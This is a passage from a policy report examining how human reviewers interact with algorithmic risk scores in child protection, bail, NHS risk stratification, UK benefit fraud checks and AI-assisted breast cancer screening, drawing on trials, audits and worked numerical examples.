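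Overrides can also make disparities worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The racial gap in bail decisions grew after the tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the judges' earlier ones or the tool's recommendations.

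Allegheny's staff decide together and Kentucky's judges mostly decide alone, which might explain some of the difference. But the two groups also do different jobs in different places, and neither study tested the effect of working in a team.

### What randomised trials found

Researchers who study overrides have to guess what would have happened without them. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) instead ran a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Child protection teams saw risk scores only for randomly chosen families. Each score summarised the family's history and did not take the new report into account.

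The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. They built an index of harm from six types of visit that can signal abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs. Children in the group with scores had slightly less harm, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although that result was less certain (p = 0.068).

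The teams investigated about the same share of families as before and were no more likely to investigate families with high scores, so they did not achieve this by following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool changed what staff discussed. With the history already summarised, they seem to have paid more attention to who was living in the home and what had recently changed. An auditor who checked only how often decisions matched scores would conclude that the tool had made no difference.

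The findings are encouraging but tentative. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them. They found no clear effect on later reports to the agency or on how many children went into foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in that number. They report that Black children with low scores faced far fewer investigations when staff could see the score, but the trial included only about 170 Black children.

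The trial tested whether a score improves human decisions. To test directly whether human review improves on a score, it would have needed a group of families whose cases the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group and concluded that staff with the tool would probably do better than the tool alone. That conclusion depends on their modelling assumptions as well as on the random allocation.

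A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Children seem to have benefited both here and in Colorado, where teams did not act on high scores, so how closely staff follow a score is a poor guide to whether it helps.

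### Why staff ignore middling scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, recorded 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Such recordings can show what staff do with a score, which decisions and outcomes do not. Only some of the teams, chosen at random, could see a score, and they were supposed to look at it after discussing the case and forming a view.

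Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores, but found scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 scale frustrating, and one caseworker called them "useless". They took a score that matched their view as confirmation and moved on, but when a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained why it might be wrong and kept their decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, and no statistical link between scores and decisions.

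Part of this pattern makes sense, because a score matters only if it could change the team's decision about whether to investigate. Hardly any score would change their minds about a report of a serious injury, and a middling score leaves them unsure if they were unsure already. The score has the most influence when the team is undecided and the number is extreme, as in one of the two decisions that changed. The team had decided not to investigate an ambiguous report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and took the uncertainty more seriously.

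The way the tool displayed its result may have added to the problem. The scale only ranks families against one another, but a score of 10 looks like an even chance. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of going into foster care within two years, and even those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. The screen showed these percentages, but staff discussed only the score.

Other parts of the pattern are harder to defend. Staff often dismissed a conflicting score because the tool used a family's past but not the new report. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to scores that agree with the team, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed. Some staff also misunderstood the tool and attributed high scores to a parent's criminal record, which the model did not use. Some admitted they had not read the training material.

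When reviewers see the score may also matter. The mammogram experiments suggest that people are less likely to follow a bad score if they form a view first, but doing so may also make them slower to accept a good one. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team saw the score after someone had read out the report but before the main discussion. That timing might be why the score influenced the discussion, though nobody has directly compared showing the score before and after reviewers form a view.

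The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and staff knew researchers were watching. Staff might have followed the scores more closely with more practice or pressure from managers. Still, the study offers a plausible reason why the effects of these tools are often small. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that adopting such tools in 121 US counties reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only about 1%.

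### From a referral to a whole register

The favourable results all come from referrals, where staff can compare the score with a caller's account. These results may not apply to a model that scores everyone on a register.

The biggest difference between Allegheny and a public body that reviews only the people it flags is that Allegheny's staff saw every report, including those with low scores. This let them catch scores that were too low, which were the errors they corrected best. Reviewers who see only flagged people can correct only scores that are too high, and Allegheny's staff were worst at correcting those.

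Another difference is that the Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, or an hour of staff time for a team of five, the usual size in Grimon and Mills's trial. At that rate, the invented office could review only 1.2% of its register each month.

The Allegheny staff in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had done the job before the tool existed, and that experience may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. For many population-scale models, no such job existed before, because nobody had searched the whole register for people to help or investigate. New reviewers have to learn from the cases the model selects, and they may never find out about the ones it misses.

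Fresh information is the condition public bodies can do most to meet. Catalonia's prisons interview everyone they score, but they have 750 staff using the tool and their prisoners cannot leave, and many assessments still lapse. Most registers cover far too many people to interview them all. For flagged cases, the closest match to the Allegheny hotline is probably a GP practice, where staff can read the notes and ring the patient. A fraud caseworker who sees only the records used to produce the score can add little until they contact the claimant.

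## Can review be limited to the people with the highest scores?

A public body that cannot review everyone can rank people by risk score and have staff work down the list until time runs out. This is the most common approach, and it usually finds more true cases per hour than choosing people at random. But the size of the team then determines who gets a review, and the body learns almost nothing about people further down the list. In the NHS, programmes for high-risk patients have often failed to reduce those patients' use of healthcare. In the UK benefits system, most of the claims that staff select for review turn out to be correct.

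### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose a team of community nurses can visit 200 patients a month. In January, the 200th patient on the ranked list has a 40% risk of an emergency admission. In June fewer people are ill, and the 200th patient has a 30% risk. Someone whose risk is 35% all year gets a visit in June but not in January. If half the nurses left, that person might not get a visit in either month. These figures are invented, but in any service that works down a ranked list until its staff run out of time, whether someone is seen will depend on staffing and other people's risk as well as their own.

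A cut-off based on need would start from what a review achieves. Let p be the chance that a person is a true case, B the benefit of reviewing a true case, H the harm of reviewing someone who is not one, and c the cost of the staff time. On average, a review does more good than harm when:

pB > (1 − p)H + c, or equivalently p > (H + c)/(B + H).

If B is £1,000, H is £100 and c is £150, the service should review everyone whose chance is above about 23%. If staff run out of time at 40%, everyone between 23% and 40% misses a worthwhile review, and their number shows how short-staffed the service is. A bigger team that could work down to 10% should still stop at 23%. A manager who just reviews as many people as staff time allows would not notice either problem.

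The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that every true case benefits equally from review. Few services could calculate H, especially if it includes the distress of a fraud inquiry. But choosing even a rough value would require a service to state how much it thinks a needless review harms the person reviewed.

Managers might choose a fixed threshold, such as a score of 70, because it produces a list their staff can handle. The threshold would then reflect staff capacity, even though it looks more like a judgement about need.

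### What the NHS gets from its high-risk lists

Limiting review to the highest scores appeals to health planners because a few patients use a large share of hospital care. In England, 5% of the population uses about half of all hospital bed-days, according to *Next Steps for Risk Stratification in the NHS* (Lewis, 2015), a discussion paper by NHS England's chief data officer at the time. The membership of that 5% changes quickly, so a service has to predict who will need care next year rather than simply contact those who needed it last year.

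Lewis considers two simpler ways to choose patients. One is a rule, such as selecting everyone aged 65 or over who had at least two unplanned admissions in the past year. Many of these patients have just had an unusually bad year and would have fewer admissions in the next one even without help, an effect called regression to the mean. The other is to ask doctors and nurses to pick. They tend to think of patients they have seen recently, and in one study that Lewis cites, doctors, nurses and case managers predicted readmissions no better than chance. Ranking by score is therefore arguably the best available way to choose, even though many of the models are only modestly accurate.

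Lewis gives an example of using a tool called PARR in an area with 130,000 patients. About 130 patients score 70 or more, and 100 of these would have an unplanned admission in the next year without extra help. This precision of 77% is much higher than the 23% in the Health Economics Unit's example because the list covers only the highest-scoring thousandth of the population.

Such a short list has low recall. Lewis says the tool would miss "600 or so" people, although the recall of 17.8% given in the same example implies about 465. Both numbers look too low. If 6.2% of the area's patients had an emergency admission, as in the Health Economics Unit's example, about 8,000 people would be admitted, and the 100 patients the tool correctly flags would be just over 1% of them. PARR was built to predict readmissions, so Lewis's figures probably leave out people who had not recently been in hospital.

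Low recall limits what even an excellent programme could do. The percentage fall in the number of people admitted equals recall multiplied by the share of correctly flagged patients whom the programme keeps out of hospital. If that share were one in five, the number of people admitted would fall by 3.6% using Lewis's recall, or by about 0.2% using the larger total. An area could raise its recall by lowering the threshold to 60, but precision would fall and the programme would need more staff time.

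In a footnote, Lewis advises that a clinician should review patients who score just below the cut-off. This could identify someone who scored 69 because of a missing diagnosis, but it would miss the much larger number of future admissions among people with ordinary scores.

Real programmes have had disappointing results. *Promising algorithms to perilous applications* (Oddy, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 51 studies of 28 models that predict how much healthcare people in general practice populations will use. Most evaluations of programmes in real use found either no change or a significant increase in the targeted patients' healthcare use. Only a third reported some benefit.

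The models seemed to work about equally well wherever researchers tested them, so poor prediction does not seem to be the main obstacle. Oddy and colleagues found little evidence that accurately identifying high-risk people leads to better services or health. They conclude that the evidence does not support further costly programmes of this kind, and call for independent checks on the systems GPs already use.

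Even so, the NHS may be relying on these tools more. According to iatroX's *Risk Stratification in the GP Contract 2026*, England's 2026/27 GP contract makes risk stratification a core requirement for primary care networks, which are groups of neighbouring GP practices. iatroX sells AI tools to clinicians, so it has an interest in describing the duty as demanding. It says networks can choose their own tool but must identify the patients who would benefit most from seeing the same GP each time. That would at least connect the scores to a promising kind of care, because Lewis lists seeing the same GP as one of the few measures with good evidence of preventing admissions.

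### Why more attention can lead to more treatment

A review can increase a patient's use of services without preventing any harm. A GP who knows a patient is "high risk" may order an extra scan to be safe. The patient may start a stronger medicine and suffer side effects. Lewis warns about both, and about the anxiety of being wrongly told that a hospital stay is likely.

Many of the admissions the model correctly predicts may be impossible to prevent. Suppose a team reviews the 130 patients in Lewis's example and prevents a tenth of the 100 expected admissions. If the reviews also put one in ten of the 130 in hospital, perhaps for tests or a reaction to a new drug, the programme prevents 10 admissions and causes 13. These rates are invented, but they show how a programme could help some patients and still raise total admissions.

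Higher use can be a good result. A nurse who visits an isolated patient may find untreated heart failure, which leads to appointments the patient needs. Those appointments would count as a failure in an evaluation that measures only appointments and admissions. But Oddy and colleagues found little evidence of better health, so it would be wrong to assume that most of the extra use is of this kind.

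One possible remedy is to choose the high-risk patients whom a review could help. Lewis calls tools that do this "impactibility models". They might identify gaps in care, such as a heart failure patient who has never been offered a beta-blocker and has no medical reason to avoid one. Since poor care is more common in deprived areas, this approach could also reduce inequality. Some US organisations have instead given lower priority to patients with dementia, mental illness or a language barrier because they expected these patients to respond poorly. Lewis considers this practice unethical and possibly unlawful in the UK.

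Staff may make a similar selection without a model. Lewis reports that clinicians often read through the high-risk list and pick the patients they think will benefit. A patient with one of the highest scores in the area can therefore get only standard care because a doctor thought the patient would struggle to follow advice. A practice that recorded why staff passed over each patient could check whether the reasons were medical.

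Regression to the mean also makes weak programmes look successful. Patients who join after a very bad year will usually have a better one next, whether or not the nurse's visits help. Lewis therefore rejects simple before-and-after comparisons and recommends randomised trials or carefully matched groups. A third option is to compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who are nearly the same but don't get the programme. A sharp threshold makes this comparison possible, though it is unfair to the patient who scores 69.

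### How the UK chooses benefit claims to review

The Department for Work and Pensions has so far used rules to select most Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. In a December 2024 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister said that the department did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select them. The selection was still automated, with a system called IRIS using data matching to identify cases, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from a child poverty charity. The National Audit Office adds that the department picks some claims at random to check for new types of error.

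The AI model the department is now testing would differ from these methods. IBTimes UK reports that researchers have warned it could disadvantage some claimants.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament. A model that selects claims for review can still lead to an investigation indirectly, because a reviewer who suspects fraud during a Targeted Case Review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team.

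The department's older model for benefit advances gives some idea of what to expect. An advance is money that a new claimant can receive before the first regular payment and repays out of later ones. The model scores each request for the risk of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker has looked at the evidence and decided whether to approve the advance.

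Caseworkers do not see the score, and they cannot tell which requests the model flagged because their queue also contains requests from a control group. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, confirms in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases, and concludes that the score does not influence their decisions.

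According to the National Audit Office, the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, but its total effect has been small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that caseworkers rejected about 7,000 of the high-risk requests the model identified over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. Ordinary improvements to the department's controls saved far more.

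Neil Couling, the department's director general for services and fraud, told MPs on the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that it was unclear whether machine learning could tackle fraud, because fraudsters do not follow obvious patterns. He said the department always involves a person because Australia, the Netherlands and Spain had got into difficulties with similar work (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, transcript, 2025).

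### The burden on people who are flagged

Targeted Case Reviews are demanding for claimants. According to the National Audit Office, claimants have two weeks to send evidence, mostly online, and then have a telephone interview. DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. Based on DWP's figures, staff found nothing wrong in about 736,000 of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25.

For some people the consequences are severe. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reports that the department repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. The Public Accounts Committee also received evidence from someone who had been through three reviews. Such accounts cannot show how common serious distress is, and research is only beginning. For the first empirical study of the scheme, *Fraud and Fair Process in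 Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants.

A ranking could make repeat reviews more likely. If someone scores highly because they are self-employed and move house often, both facts will still be true after a reviewer has cleared the claim. Unless the model accounts for the clean result, they will be near the top of the next list. GP practices that use Eclipse can exclude a patient from an alert for up to 12 months, and a benefits office could do the same for people it has recently cleared. It would then miss anyone whose circumstances changed in that time.

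DWP says reviews can help claimants. Its staff have found people who were receiving too little Universal Credit and have told others about further support. But Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee that reviews now reveal few underpayments. At best, a review changes nothing for most people whose claims are correct.

Review burdens some groups more than others. For the advances model, the department compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud among the people flagged. It found that the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. Legitimate applicants still got their money, with a median delay of one day, but a referral could require them to find more evidence.

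Couling attributed the excess to the model flagging unusual but lawful claims, such as those from couples in which one partner is a pensioner. An MP objected that people aged 45 to 54 are well below pension age, and Couling answered that pensioners can have much younger partners. That may explain some of the excess, but Couling gave no figures for how much.

The department had enough data to test only one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, which was age. It therefore could not say whether the model over-refers disabled people or members of particular ethnic groups. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that tests of this model and several pilot tools also found disparities by relationship status and reported illness.

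Equal precision would not make the burden equal either. Suppose a model flags 20% of one group and 8% of another, and a quarter of the flags in each group are right. The model passes the department's test because it selects people from each group in proportion to the level of fraud. Yet 15 in every 100 people in the first group go through a needless review, compared with 6 in the second. People in the first group who have done nothing wrong are reviewed more often because fraud is more common among others who resemble them.

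The department accepts that people with certain protected characteristics are overrepresented in Targeted Case Reviews. It argues that the rules do not target those characteristics, that some groups have higher error rates, and that the extra errors found justify the approach.

The savings calculation leaves this burden out and so sets H, the harm of a needless review, at zero. The programme cost about £358 million up to March 2025, and the department estimates that the errors found will save £1.17 billion, or more than £3 for every £1 spent. That meets the government's target for such work, but it is an average, and how far down the list to go depends on what the last reviews achieve.

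### Missed cases stay out of sight

When the predicted outcome is a hospital admission, analysts can eventually identify missed cases by looking up the scores of patients who were admitted. By then, a low score may already have caused harm. Lewis warns that clinicians may play down new symptoms in someone they believe to be low risk, which could delay a diagnosis.

A wrong benefit payment can continue for years without anyone noticing. By scaling up the results from a sample of claims, the department estimates that it overpaid £6.35 billion in Universal Credit in 2024–25. It recorded new overpayments worth £1.35 billion that year, about a fifth as much. According to the National Audit Office, the department can tell which particular claims are wrong only if staff review them or something else brings them to its attention.

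An office without such a sample could not tell how much it was missing. Suppose an office has 50,000 claims, reviews the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 300 errors. Its precision is 30%. Its recall depends on how many errors the other 49,000 claims contain:

| Error rate among unreviewed claims | Errors missed | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 245 | 55% |
| 2% | 980 | 23% |
| 5% | 2,450 | 11% |

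The office's records look the same in all three cases. A manager could report a steady 30% hit rate for years while a new type of error spread through claims that nobody opened. The ICO may also treat a low score that nobody reviews as an automated decision if someone misses out on an important service because of it.

### What the next model learns

Most organisations update their models with the results of past reviews. If staff reviewed only some people, those results give a distorted picture of everyone else. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from.

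Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, and one in ten is wrong in each district. In the first year, staff check 800 random claims in the north and 200 in the south, and find 80 errors in the north and 20 in the south. If an analyst treats every unreviewed claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 0.8% in the north and 0.2% in the south. A model trained on this data would rate northern claims as four times as risky. The office would send even more reviewers north, find more errors there and take this as proof that the model was right.

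The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting only reviewed claims, which gives 10% in both districts. This works because staff chose claims at random within each district. If they had picked the claims with the highest scores, the reviewed claims would differ from the rest in ways the analyst could not fully correct for, and the model would have no examples of problems in low-scoring claims.

The same gap makes it hard to judge whether a new model is better. Suppose the office with 50,000 claims tests a new model on last year's data. Of the new model's top 1,000 claims, 600 were also in the old model's top 1,000, and reviewers found errors in 200 of those 600. Nobody reviewed the other 400. The new model looks worse because its top 1,000 include only 200 known errors, compared with 300 for the old model. It would be better if more than 100 of the 400 unreviewed claims contain errors, but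 the office can't know that without reviewing some of them.

The recorded outcome also depends on how thoroughly staff looked. After the pandemic, the department rechecked claims it had accepted with fewer checks, and Couling was puzzled that it found so little fraud. Analysts explained that the department's annual sampling exercise examined claims in much more detail. Couling then proposed reviewing claims by the same method, which is how Targeted Case Reviews began, according to the Public Accounts Committee transcript. A model trained on the lighter checks would have learned to treat many incorrect claims as correct. Reviews rushed because of a backlog could therefore weaken a model for years after the backlog has gone.

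Preventive care has a different version of the problem. If a nurse's visits keep a high-risk patient out of hospital, the patient's high score looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records may give similar patients lower scores and so cause them to lose the visits that were keeping them well. To avoid this, the health service has to record who received help and allow for its effect when retraining the model.

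The advances model has some protection against these distortions. The department feeds caseworkers' decisions back into it, and because the queue includes a control group, some of those decisions concern people the model would not have flagged. The control group also made the comparison with random selection possible. The National Audit Office notes that the department must keep reassessing the model's fairness as new data changes the model.

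### Would untargeted checks be any better?

Agencies reply that without a ranking they would have to disturb more people to find the same number of errors. If random checks find an error in 8 claims out of 100 and targeted checks find one in 24 out of 100, an office would have to review 3,000 people at random, or 1,000 chosen by score, to find 240 errors. Random checks would put 2,760 people with correct claims through a review, compared with 760 for targeted checks. Couling made the financial argument to MPs, saying of false referrals that "it burns money to look at the cases".

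This argument is strong when the ranking is good, and the threefold advantage of the advances model supports it. The evidence for Targeted Case Reviews is less clear. In 2024–25 reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they examined, while the department found them in 24% of the random sample for its annual statistics. On the face of it, the department would have found errors more often by choosing claims at random.

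The lower hit rate of Targeted Case Reviews has a reasonable explanation. The annual sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. The reviews had also saved 11% more money than planned. The department says that targeting raises the share of reviewed claims found to have errors by about 12 percentage points. The National Audit Office reports this claim alongside the lower hit rate, and notes the department's view that the two exercises are hard to compare.

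By December 2025 the hit rate had risen to about 28%. Couling attributed the rise to running the full version of the review after testing a partial one. If so, at least some of the improvement came from checking each claim more thoroughly, and the rise does not show that the department had become better at choosing claims. The programme already includes randomly selected cases. If staff review these in the same way as the targeted ones and count the same errors, the difference in hit rates would show how much the targeting adds.

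Some errors can also be prevented without singling anyone out, an option that the comparison between targeted and random reviews omits. Schofield told MPs that overpayments from undeclared wages had almost disappeared for employees, because employers report pay to the tax authority and the benefits system receives the figures as they arrive. Most of the remaining overpayments linked to earnings involve self-employed people, who report their own income. The department is also starting to ask Universal Credit claimants regularly to confirm or update their details, after reviews showed that many errors came from unreported changes. It expects this to save about £1 billion over five years. These requests go to far more people than reviews do, but responding takes each person much less effort.

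## Can some cases safely get less review than others?

Some breast cancer screening scans can safely get less review than others. A Swedish trial cut scan readings by 44%, mostly by having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk scans, and women in the trial were no more likely to have a cancer that screening had missed. Public bodies could also decide how closely to review each case based on how likely the model is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. Few have the data to do this well, because they seldom know how often their own reviewers are wrong.

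### A price for reviewers' time

Staff who review the highest scores first may spend much of their time confirming correct predictions. Review is more useful where the model is likely to be wrong, the mistake would be serious, and a person could do better.

One rule combines these considerations. Let M be the expected loss if the model's decision stands, which is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Let R be the expected loss if a reviewer decides instead, and t the time the review takes. The office reviews the case when:

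(M − R)/t > λ

Here λ is the minimum benefit required per minute of review, and it is the same for every case. To set it, the office ranks its cases by (M − R)/t from highest to lowest, works down the list until its reviewers' time runs out, and sets λ just below the value for the last case that fits.

This example uses three invented benefit claims. Each has a score, which is the chance that the claim is incorrect, and the software stops the payment if the score is above 50%. For simplicity, wrongly paying any given claim does as much harm as wrongly stopping its payment.

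| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| Software's decision | Stop | Pay | Pay |
| Chance that the software is wrong | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Chance that a reviewer would be wrong | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Cost of a mistake | £500 | £200 | £4,000 |
| Expected loss that a review prevents | £10 | £60 | £80 |
| Review time | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min |
| Loss prevented per minute | £0.50 | £3 | £2 |

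If the office has an hour, it should review B and C and let the software decide A, even though A has the highest score. Those two reviews prevent £140 of losses. If staff went by score, they would review A and B, prevent £70, and have too little time left for C. Any price between 50p and £2 leads to reviewing B and C. With only 20 minutes, the price would rise above £2 and the office would review only B.

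The price can also determine how deep a review should be. Suppose the first five minutes spent checking claim B prevent £25 of the loss, and another 15 minutes prevent the remaining £35, or about £2.33 a minute. The full review is worthwhile at a price of £1.50 a minute, but at £3 the reviewer should stop after five minutes.

A manager can use the price to decide whether to hire. If it is £1.50 a minute, an extra hour of review prevents about £90 of losses, so hiring is worthwhile if an hour of staff time costs less than that. If reviewers do worse than the model on some kind of case, M − R is negative and the office should not review those cases, even if it has time to spare.

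Putting a figure on harm to people is the weak point here, as it is when setting the cut-off for high scores. If the office counts only its own losses, it will assign reviewers to the cases that could lose it money, and no one will review the payments that the software wrongly stops.

### What the rule needs to know

The simplest way to route cases is to refer them to a person when the model's prediction is uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow. The office needs only the model's score, m, and can rank cases by m(1 − m), which is largest when the score is 50%.

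When an outcome is rare, choosing the most uncertain cases for review may not change which cases are reviewed. If nobody's risk is above 50%, as in Douglas County, the highest scores are also the most uncertain, so the office gets the same list as it would by choosing the highest scores.

In 2018 Madras and colleagues raised a different objection, that the method ignores how accurate the reviewer is. Some cases are hard for everyone, so sending them to a reviewer wastes time. Their alternative, learning to defer, also takes the reviewer's likely errors into account.

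Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated this as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of human effort. They used software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. For each photograph, they predicted how likely the software and a doctor each were to be wrong, then gave the software the photographs where its advantage over the doctor was greatest. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the software alone about 4%. Dividing the work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

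Part of the gain came from differences between the software and doctors that don't show in their average error rates. The software made no mistakes on a group of about 40% of the photographs, while doctors were more reliable on about 5%. The rest of the gain came from using the time saved to have more doctors look at each remaining photograph. Sorting the photographs by the software's own uncertainty alone also helped, but less. Sorting them by their true error rates gave much better results than sorting by predicted ones, so Raghu and colleagues suggest that working on predicting errors may now be more useful than improving the diagnosis.

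They could do all this because several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then agreed on the right answer. A benefits office usually has only one caseworker's decision on each claim and often never learns whether it was right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the model and the referral rule together, using samples of the expert's past decisions, so that the model can specialise in the cases it will not refer. Alves and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable for real workplaces, because the model will be least accurate on the cases it was expected to refer. If half the team is off sick, the software has to decide those cases anyway. A public body with unpredictable staffing therefore has good reason to train the model on every kind of case.

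Later methods account for workload. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a fixed penalty each time the system uses an expert, which works much like λ. But a penalty fixed during training cannot adjust when a team's hours change from week to week. Alves and colleagues' system assigns cases within each reviewer's limit for the day to minimise the total cost of mistakes. For each past case, it needs only one reviewer's decision and the right answer. In tests on financial fraud, it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The nine fraud analysts in those tests were simulated because no large enough set of real decisions by several people was available.

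*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning what each reviewer is good at as they work. It notes that most earlier methods learn this from past records. The new approach would suit an office without good records, but only if staff soon found out which decisions were right.

An agency could get some of the missing data on errors by having its ordinary caseworkers decide a few hundred claims that specialists also examine in depth. Meanwhile, it can set the level of review by what is at stake, which doesn't require that data. For example, it could fully review every decision that would stop someone's only income and skip review for decisions to send a reminder.

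### Sweden's trial of single reading

The best field evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In one group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with high scores.

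*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last round.

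| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made about 1.2 readings per woman with AI and 2.1 without. With AI, they found 76 more cancers, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, since 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue.

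The interval cancers matter most for judging whether lighter review is safe, because they include the cancers that readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers narrowly ruled out a 20% increase, as they had set out to do, but did not establish that interval cancers fell.

Radiologists in the trial's AI group read fewer scans, but they also had the software's marks to help them. Those marks may have led them to cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught. A public body that halved its reviews without giving reviewers any new help could not expect the same result.

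### Germany's scans tagged as normal

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists chose how long to spend on scans that software had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could use an AI-supported viewer if they wished. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists using the viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on these scans and 67 seconds on the others. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women.

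Radiologists found far fewer cancers per hour of reading among scans with the normal tag than among the rest. In the AI group, 154,891 scans had the tag. Reading them all once, at 39 seconds each, takes about 1,680 hours, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or one for every 84 hours. Among the other 105,848 scans they found 1,659, or roughly one for every 71 minutes. Radiologists also called back 1,905 women whose scans had the normal tag, and 99% of these women turned out not to have cancer.

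Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women. Whether 84 hours is too long to spend finding one cancer depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because scans were not assigned at random. Some radiologists looked at the tags first, read the normal scans in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers changed their statistical method to correct for this. They also had no figures yet on interval cancers, so they could not tell how many cancers went undetected among the scans tagged as normal. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

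A Spanish trial went further and tested a strategy in which no radiologist read the scans that software rated low-risk. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but also raised the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the trial applied this strategy and standard double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women. Radiologists therefore still read every low-risk scan for the double reading, and no woman had to rely on the software alone.

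### Why screening is an easier case

A cancer screening programme usually finds out which cancers it missed, because the woman later develops symptoms or has another scan, and a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. A public body often never learns which cases it missed, so it could halve its reviews, see no rise in known mistakes, and wrongly conclude that the change was safe.

The radiologists are also specialists who interpret hundreds of scans a week, and most of what they need is in the images. A reviewer in a benefits office may have to call the claimant and wait for documents. PRAIM's radiologists took about a minute per scan, while a Targeted Case Review takes hours. A reviewer who looks quickly at a benefit claim therefore probably catches much less than a radiologist who looks quickly at a scan.

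MASAI also differs in that a low-risk scan still got a full reading by one expert, while most people on a public register get no review at all. The trial did not test leaving low-risk cases unreviewed, so it is not evidence that this is safe. It is more relevant to agencies where two people already check each decision. They could keep the second check for cases the model scores as high-risk.

An agency also cannot expect to save 44% of its own reviewing time. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving depends on the threshold chosen. An agency could set the threshold to get any saving it wanted, so it needs to know how many errors it would miss at that setting.

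### Canada's visa triage

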